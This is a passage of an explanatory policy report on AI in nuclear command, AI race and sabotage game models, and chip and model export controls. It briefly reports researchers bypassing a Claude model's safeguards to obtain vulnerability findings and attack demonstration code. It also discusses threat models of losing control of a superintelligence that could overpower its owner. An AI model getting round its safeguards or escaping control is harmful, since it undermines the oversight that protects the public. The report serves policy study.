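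A government that breaks a political statement loses some trust. A ratified treaty creates a legal duty to other states, and a domestic statute can bind officials at home even if rivals promise nothing. The American provision is weaker than most statutes because its wording, that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", gives a court little to enforce. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to a new defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). It concerns weapons in general, so it would not by itself settle how AI may be used in nuclear warning.

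China's statements are broad. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi took the phrase "always under human control" to his talks with President Trump in September. China also has a long-standing policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which reduces the pressure to act on a warning if China is willing to wait until an attack has hit it.

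Russia's position is vaguer. Participants in the Federation's workshop in February 2025 counted four of the five major nuclear powers as having agreed to political statements on human control. By August 2026 Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said something of the kind, including Russia, India and Pakistan but not Israel or North Korea. Jensen and colleagues qualify their count with "in some form", which allows for a wide range of promises.

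Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it easy to disavow an AI that launches weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing one. Older agreements are also disappearing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The agreement between Biden and Xi still had some value because it showed that major powers could agree on the subject at all, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). China refuses to discuss the size of its arsenal, so AI is one of the few nuclear subjects the two governments can discuss. Meanwhile, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

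### Making human control something people can check

The phrase "human in the loop" could describe either a general who studies the radar data for ten minutes or one who presses a button because a screen prompts him to. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that the phrase has historically meant more than making the launch decision. People also checked information from the warning systems and dealt with technical faults, duties that a definition covering only the decision would leave out.

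In September 2026, two members of an unofficial US–China dialogue proposed more specific rules in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their ideas. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words for different levels of automation.

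Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. The two governments agreed later that month to set up an incident channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but neither has publicly endorsed the experts' wider proposals.

A shared definition will take work. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the same dialogue produced two parallel lists of AI terms, one American and one Chinese, because each side's experts needed to know what the other side meant. Agreeing on tests may be easier than on a phrase. The first and last rows below follow from the September proposals, and the others would apply the same approach to warning and advice.

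| Requirement | How an inspector with a security clearance could test it |
|---|---|
| No AI can order a nuclear launch | Trace every connection to the launch systems and confirm that each order needs human action |
| No single AI model interprets both kinds of warning sensor | Feed false data to one sensor in a test system and see whether the other also reports an attack |
| Officers can reject an AI's assessment | Include false alarms in drills and count how many the crews reject |
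| Leaders know which claims come from AI | Ask them after an exercise, and check that they could see the original data |
| Any change to an AI model requires new approval | Compare the software in use with the approved version |
| A named person approves any cyberattack that could reach a rival's nuclear systems | Match each operation in the logs to an approval given beforehand |

The drills would let officials track over time how often crews accept false alarms. If crews reject all of 30 false alarms, an inspector can say with 95 per cent confidence that they would accept fewer than about 10 per cent of similar ones. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 alarms without a mistake. The drills also need equipment separate from the live warning system, because in 1979 a training tape caused a false alarm in the live American system.

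Approving each new version would slow the adoption of better models, but nuclear equipment already goes through strict certification. Hays warns that newer satellite networks are arriving faster than officials can decide how to certify them. An AI model that changes every few months would make this problem worse. Officials could allow frequent updates for maintenance or training software and reserve the full process for anything that affects a warning.

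The United States has no agreed method for judging such proposals, according to the Federation's workshop. Participants wanted officials to compare each use of AI with other ways of achieving the same thing, and with leaving the old equipment alone.

### Promises that nobody can verify

Critics doubt that a pledge of human control is worth much, because it would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what software runs inside a command bunker. Even if a government let foreign inspectors in, it could replace the software an hour after they left.

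A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons needs less verification than most arms control, because governments gain little by cheating. A government that secretly let an AI launch its weapons would add a risk of destroying itself by accident, and the system couldn't deter enemies who didn't know about it. Secretly exceeding a limit on warheads, by comparison, gives a government a larger arsenal. Some governments might still be tempted to cheat on the ban, especially if they feared that a first strike would kill their leaders before they could order a response.

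A rival's promises about how it uses AI for warning and advice are harder to rely on, because faster assessment is attractive in a crisis and a state could adopt it without visibly changing its forces. Governments could exchange partial evidence, such as descriptions of past false alarms, the rules their officers follow and the results of exercises. This might correct a mistaken belief that the other side had automated its retaliation, but it would not expose a government determined to lie.

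Much of the benefit does not depend on what the rival does, though. If American crews learn to reject false alarms, they reduce the risk of an accidental American launch whether or not Russian crews do the same. Congress could require inspectors with security clearances to run the tests in the table and report to its committees in secret. Voters would have to trust the inspectors, as they already do on most nuclear matters.

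Perry World House argues that two other obstacles to agreements are overstated. AI changes quickly, but armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement would not become obsolete as soon as a company released a better model. And because much of the technology is commercial, governments could refer to public testing standards instead of revealing classified ones. The second argument is stronger for general reliability than for nuclear warning, where the most important data will stay secret.

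### When automation strengthens deterrence

Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that AI could reduce nuclear risk if governments use it well. Better warning would help leaders recognise false alarms, and more resilient forces would convince an enemy that a first strike could not succeed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin sees opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance, provided governments put avoiding catastrophe first. When a model predicts that a cooling pump will fail, for example, engineers have days to check the prediction.

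These are good reasons to reject a complete ban on AI in nuclear forces, but they do not justify automation that gives leaders less time to decide. Software that finds a working radio link after an attack lets a president postpone the decision, because the order will still get through later. But a system that recommends a response within seconds of a warning encourages the president to decide sooner.

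Automatic retaliation is the hardest case. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans have less power to hold back. The Soviet Union built a similar system, called Perimeter, although accounts by former officials describe a small crew in a bunker who would still have had to act. A state with few weapons and a vulnerable capital could find automatic retaliation reasonable.

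The same lack of restraint is disastrous if the alarm is false. In the earlier example, two independent kinds of sensor agree on a false alarm about once in 1,000 years. If every such alarm caused an automatic launch, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 50 years would be about 5 per cent. If a single AI model interpreted both kinds of sensor, false alarms would come every ten years on average, and the chance of war over 50 years would be more than 99 per cent. No plausible gain in deterrence justifies the higher risk, and even the 5 per cent risk would be hard to defend.

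A state that worries about losing its leaders has safer options. It can keep more submarines at sea, protect its communications, and arrange in advance which officials take over if the president dies. These measures cost money, and a state that waits to launch may lose the missiles in its silos. But waiting can give a leader hours more to decide, compared with the five minutes AI added in the example, and if the alarm was false, the leader will find out when no missiles arrive.

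## Racing for advantage, and the threat of sabotage

A government can keep careful human control of its nuclear weapons and still fear that a rival's AI will one day make them useless. The fear is of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The only state with superintelligence might be able to locate every enemy submarine or cripple an enemy's army with a cyberattack. Nobody knows whether either is possible. But a government that takes the possibility seriously has a reason to hurry, even if it thinks hurrying is dangerous. If it slows down alone, its rival's haste still endangers it, and it is less likely to build superintelligence first.

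### How rivalry reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

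In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

$$\frac{s e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{e n}$$

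If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. They take less care when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. They take more care when μ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
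|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to catch up. When every team's capabilities are public, a leader that is far ahead can be careful, but one with a close rival takes more risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a later model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors were also especially dangerous. In that model, safety research could even increase the risk, because it encouraged states to deploy immature systems sooner.

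The percentages show the direction of each effect at best, since no real race has one winner and a single choice of safety level. The model also leaves out agreements. Knowing a rival's progress does harm when a state can use it only to decide how much to rush, but two states that want to slow down together need that knowledge to check each other's promises.

### Two states and a payoff table

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when such promises would hold. The paper was written for RAND, an American research organisation that works on defence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace people on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two states each choose a careful or an accelerated pace. The state that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. A careful state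 facing an accelerating one has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. If either state accelerates, both states' payoffs fall by c to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Each cell gives this state's average payoff, then its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| c = 10, this state is careful | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
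| c = 10, this state accelerates | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |
| c = 40, this state is careful | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| c = 40, this state accelerates | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

At a cost of 10, accelerating pays better whatever the rival does, so both states accelerate and get 50 when they could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left side is 24 in this example. At a cost of 40, a state does best to match its rival, so mutual care is stable once both sides expect it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. A state should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely (24/40) to be careful too. If the cost were 100, the threshold would be 24 per cent. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a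 moratorium on superintelligence.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree on the costs, which is optimistic. A single government that doubts the costs are high can start the race. If it believes the cost is 10, it will accelerate, and a rival that believes the cost is 40 then does better to accelerate too.

Restraint also gets harder as AGI seems to get closer. In a version of the race with many rounds, states also earn something each round from ordinary AI progress. With the cost at 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving in any round, mutual care holds if it earns each state at least 1.6 more per round than breaking away would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn each state at least 14 more.

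All of this assumes a large prize for coming first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the race as a marathon rather than a sprint to a finish line, with countries competing to spread AI through their economies. In that kind of race, the state that comes second loses much less. If B were 80 instead of 20, the left side of the inequality would fall to 6, and the dilemma would disappear even at the lower cost.

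### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the opposite assumption, that coming first could be decisive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, and that because every government knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

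The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. If it disliked what it found, it might secretly corrupt a training run, then launch open cyberattacks on datacentres, then strike them or their power supply with missiles. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The rival would have a chance to back down at each step.

Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Its main example of a red line is an intelligence recursion, its term for recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can replace it with an arrangement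 they can verify.

*Superintelligence Strategy* has two companion aims. One is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, partly by controlling chips and protecting model weights. The other is competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen the American economy and armed forces.

Nonproliferation and MAIM conflict in practice, because security that keeps out thieves also keeps out the foreign spies and saboteurs that MAIM depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI assets first in importance. Guarding the model weights closely while leaving the buildings and power lines exposed would partly resolve the conflict. A rival could then halt the project but not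 copy the model, though the rival would also see less of what the project was doing.

### When sabotage is worth the risk

A state that fears its rival's project will consider an attack if the loss it expects to avoid is larger than the expected cost:

$$d \times r \times L > k + w \times W$$

Here d is the chance that the project, if left alone, would make the rival dominant or produce an AI that nobody controls. L is the loss if either happens, and r is the share of the danger that sabotage would remove. On the right, k is the direct cost of the attack, w is the chance that it leads to war, and W is the loss from that war. The table uses invented values, with L at 100, W at 200 and k at 1.

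| Case | d | r | w | Loss avoided | Cost | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 30% | 50% | 5% | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| Cyberattack, but the rival recovers quickly | 30% | 20% | 5% | 6 | 11 | No |
| Cyberattack on a project that looks less decisive | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5 | 11 | No |
| Missile strike | 30% | 80% | 20% | 24 | 41 | No |
| Missile strike when dominance looks close | 80% | 80% | 20% | 64 | 41 | Yes |
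| Cyberattack during an existing war | 30% | 50% | 2% | 15 | 5 | Yes |

The missile strike becomes worthwhile only near the end, when the attacker has the least time to check its information. The last row matters because of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Once fighting had started, attacking datacentres would add little further danger and would look much more attractive.

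Even if one state is willing to attack, the other may not be deterred. Suppose the racing state gains G if it succeeds and loses S if sabotage stops it, which happens with probability m. It will still race if

$$(1 - m) \times G > m \times S$$

If world dominance is worth 20 times as much as the lost project, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter the attempt. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this objection in words. It argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, so a state that wanted to deter its rival would have to threaten attacks on other things the rival values. That would increase S, but also the chance of war. MIRI has no general objection to force. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that states in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike.

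Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued similarly that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop the race, because a determined rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is reasonable, but slowing a rival or making it more careful falls short of deterring it, so a government that relied on MAIM would still have to prepare for the rival's success.

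### Red lines that nobody can see

A threat works only if the state making it can tell when to carry it out. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI projects progress gradually and partly out of sight. A state could let AI do 60 per cent of its research, then 70, then 80, without taking a step that obviously justified an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

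Events since then support the critics. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and still disagreed with the company about whether its models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. A foreign intelligence service would have to answer the same question from incomplete, stolen information, and might then risk war by acting on its answer.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a red line doesn't need to be precise. The United States has left unclear which cyberattacks on its infrastructure might bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has taken down its power grid. Courts also enforce imprecise words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to clarify their limits through talks or, if talks fail, through early, milder attacks. But states may not agree that anything has happened when research is automated, whereas everyone notices when a power grid goes down, even if they disagree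 about the response.

Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a believable threat, and it would learn this only from the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly reply that espionage provides some of this information, since many AI companies have weak security. But it would stop providing it if the companies tightened their security, as nearly every security expert advises.

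MIRI considers it plausible that an intelligence recursion would happen too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Months would be enough time for a cyberattack, though perhaps not for several rounds of warning and negotiation.

MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large datacentres. Inspectors and satellites can see factories and big buildings. But such limits would also hold back harmless uses of AI. Both countries have already built enormous datacentres, so a limit set now would have to allow them or require governments to dismantle them.

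### How long a damaged project stays down

Destroying a datacentre does not destroy the model if its owner keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere. The attacker is mostly buying time. If a developer's compute normally triples each year, roughly the rate at which Epoch AI estimates the world's capacity is growing, an attack that destroys a share z of it sets the developer back by

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(1/(1 - z)\right)}{\ln 3} \text{ years}$$

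MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Destroying 11 per cent of a developer's compute would delay it by 39 days, destroying half by nearly eight months, and destroying 90 per cent by about two years. To cause a six-month delay, an attacker would have to destroy 42 per cent, which would be hard when sites are spread across a continent. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could move training to other sites or build hardened ones underground.

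MIRI's critique cites war games about superintelligence that its author has taken part in, where the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. The attacks slowed both sides, but he has not yet seen one halt AI development. He admits that this is a small sample.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case on this point than on red lines. Frontier datacentres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily bury them, and hardening them takes time that a racing state would rather spend on research. The formula also assumes that replacement chips keep arriving. Hendrycks and Khoja believe a powerful state could block the supply for months or years, so even modest damage would last. Sabotaging the supply chain would therefore probably achieve more than attacking any one building, though it would also hurt every other country that needed chips.

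### Attacks that lead to war

Hendrycks and Khoja cite American ambiguity about nuclear retaliation as evidence that vague threats deter. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of threat, from the 2018 nuclear posture review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American datacentres. If vague threats protect the power grid, they should protect datacentres too, and MAIM then loses much of its force.

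Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a saboteur doesn't need to be identified, because the risk of losing the project deters its owner no matter who would cause the loss. An anonymous attack does carry less risk of retaliation, but if a transformer outside a datacentre catches fire and nobody admits to starting it, the owner doesn't learn which of its activities a rival considers unacceptable. The owner may also blame the wrong country, or mistake an accident or a stray AI agent for sabotage.

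A state that is behind might prefer theft to sabotage. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very probably steal an American model, which would narrow the gap without destroying anything. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might lack the compute to compete even if it had the same model.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would attack and delay American development by at least six months. If that happened, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole prediction.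 The three probabilities are one researcher's guesses, and raising each to 80 per cent would double the result.

The first claim may be the weakest. Delaney himself points out that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable dozens of nuclear warheads, and a state that could still lose its largest cities would not be dominant in a useful sense. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of the hype about AI transforming deterrence. But a government could attack because it mistakenly believes superintelligence would be decisive, so MAIM's dangers do not depend on that belief being true.

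Hendrycks and Khoja respond that many of these complaints are really about the race, which would tempt states to sabotage each other even if no one had named the practice. They are largely right, and this supports their advice to discuss limits in advance and start with mild measures. It gives much less support to leaving one's own datacentres exposed, because a state that does so is certain to become more vulnerable, while its rival may not show restraint in return.

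### A crash programme to win first

Other strategists want the United States and its allies to win the race rather than restrain it, by building superintelligence first and using it to protect liberal democracy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. If he is right, a democracy that holds back is trusting its survival to an authoritarian rival's promise to do the same.

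Kreps argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could help stability, because the ambiguous period before AGI is the dangerous one. Brundage argues in the same collection that unbridled competition invites disaster. A shorter period of uncertainty offers fewer occasions for a crisis, but it also leaves a frightened rival less time to try mild measures. The table above suggests that the rival would then go straight to a strike.

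Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a crash programme but argue that it is self-defeating. They see three barriers between starting such a race and benefiting from it.

The first risk of racing to build superintelligence is war. If superintelligence would let its owner ignore a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival has a strong reason to attack before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk: the rival does not understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival believes it can win the race. The case for racing assumes that the rival does understand the stakes, and a project of this size is unlikely to stay secret. If the rival believes it can win, the race is close and the United States might lose.

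A programme that survives sabotage must still keep control of the AI it builds. An advantage is decisive only if it arrives too fast for others to match, and developers have the least time to find faults when progress is very fast. Katzke and Futerman observe that an AI able to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat the army of the state that owns it, though they do not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

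The last barrier is domestic, because whoever controlled a successful programme would hold enormous power over their own country. If a programme had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each barrier, which is another invented figure, it would get past all three only about half the time.

Advocates of a crash programme argue that A − B in the payoff table is large. Katzke and Futerman reply that whatever makes A − B large also makes c large, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. This is a strong argument against starting a race with a rival that is willing to hold back, but it is weaker once the rival is already racing. Accelerating can then be the better of two bad choices, as it is in the table even at a cost of 40. An advocate could also say that a rival may be worried enough to compete without being sure enough to start a war. Wildeford and Delaney write that such an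 advocate might harden the datacentres, hide the state of the project and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

Katzke and Futerman argue less convincingly that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make a mutual ban easier to verify. The companies nearest to automating AI research sell versions of the same models to the public and run them on the same kinds of chips. An agreement would have to account for that overlap.

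A government can reduce the danger without settling any of this. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also from RAND, favours mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war. Better defences make a rival's lead less frightening, so they reduce both the prize for coming first and d in the sabotage inequality. The rival may still mistake preparations to survive an attack for preparations to launch one.

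## Keeping advanced AI from rivals and criminals

A government can also try to keep the most capable AI from its rivals, which is less dangerous than threatening their datacentres and works against criminals too. It can ban chip sales to them or stop foreign datacentres from renting chips to them. AI companies can guard their model weights, turn away customers, and try to prevent people from training a copy on a model's answers. Chips are the easiest of these to control because a few factories make them in known numbers, while weights and answers are files and text, which are much easier to move.

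### Chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The current rule, from January, is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, now decides case by case on chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but no longer the best. It still refuses anything stronger by default. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its memory is below a certain speed and its total processing performance, a measure of how fast it does arithmetic, is below 21,000. The H200 scores about 15,800.

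The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips over the internet. These conditions limit how many chips China gets and confirm what they are, but do much less to show how a buyer uses them.

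The case-by-case review also depends on the officials who run it. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

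Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, before it stopped shipping them without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. The tightest limit on legal H200 sales therefore came from China's own government, which wants to depend less on American technology even though its companies are short of computing power.

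### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. Until November, American rules mostly covered where a chip was, so Chinese companies could get around them by renting. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian datacentres to Chinese customers. American officials also suspect it of sending restricted Nvidia chips on to China, which would be more serious.

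The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials suspect of spying for China.

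On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for 11 hours. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The committee's Republicans said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had made. These accounts come from politicians with their own aims. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges in the case as of 1 December, and noted that much of the story rests on unnamed officials.

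Members of both parties now want to know what the government told Nvidia. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence before selling to a particular customer. Nvidia says it received no such letter about Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to protect relations with China. If so, an official who knew about a suspected leak had a diplomatic reason not to stop it, and better detection would not have helped.

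In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on renting AI chips remotely. Unusually, it credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a datacentre that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H200s, to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, unless the customer is American.

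The rule counts linked datacentres together, and it applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers later. But a Chinese company could still rent 750 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, or rent through a front company that hides its owner. Dividing the chips this way is bad for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it hardly matters for running many copies of a finished model. By the estimates given earlier for agents on long tasks, 750 H200s could do the work of several hundred to several thousand experts. The threshold therefore restricts training much more than expert work.

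Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track chips after they are sold. Tracking could show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not who was renting it.

### What China loses in computing power

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the number of smuggled chips was still unknown after Huang's testimony. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

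Legal sales are easier to estimate. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 H200s. This is consistent with a Reuters report, cited by AsiaOne, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be more than six times as many. An H200 does roughly 40 per cent as much arithmetic as one of Nvidia's more recent chips, so those 600,000 would equal about 3,300 of the 72-chip racks described earlier, or 7 per cent of the racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

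That is a small share of the world's supply, but the chips in Hong Kong could run the equivalent of 500,000 to 5 million expert workers on long tasks. The number might be somewhat lower because older chips run models less efficiently. Even if export controls leave China with far less computing power than the United States, it can still have a very large digital workforce.

### The June order against Anthropic

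In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to an AI model instead of a chip. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

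The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help they could also get from a Chinese model.

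Anthropic is an interested party, but it named the models, so others could check. On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

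The government therefore got a repair in 18 days, which a slower legal process might not have achieved. But export law was a poor tool because it sorts users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners, an American criminal could have kept using the model. The order also locked out the security staff of friendly governments. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet prevent every bypass.

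In November the remote-access rule deleted an export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had created the classification in 2025, and its successor had declined to enforce it. Companies therefore no longer have a general export category that identifies sensitive weights. The next restriction on a model will probably also come in a letter to one company.

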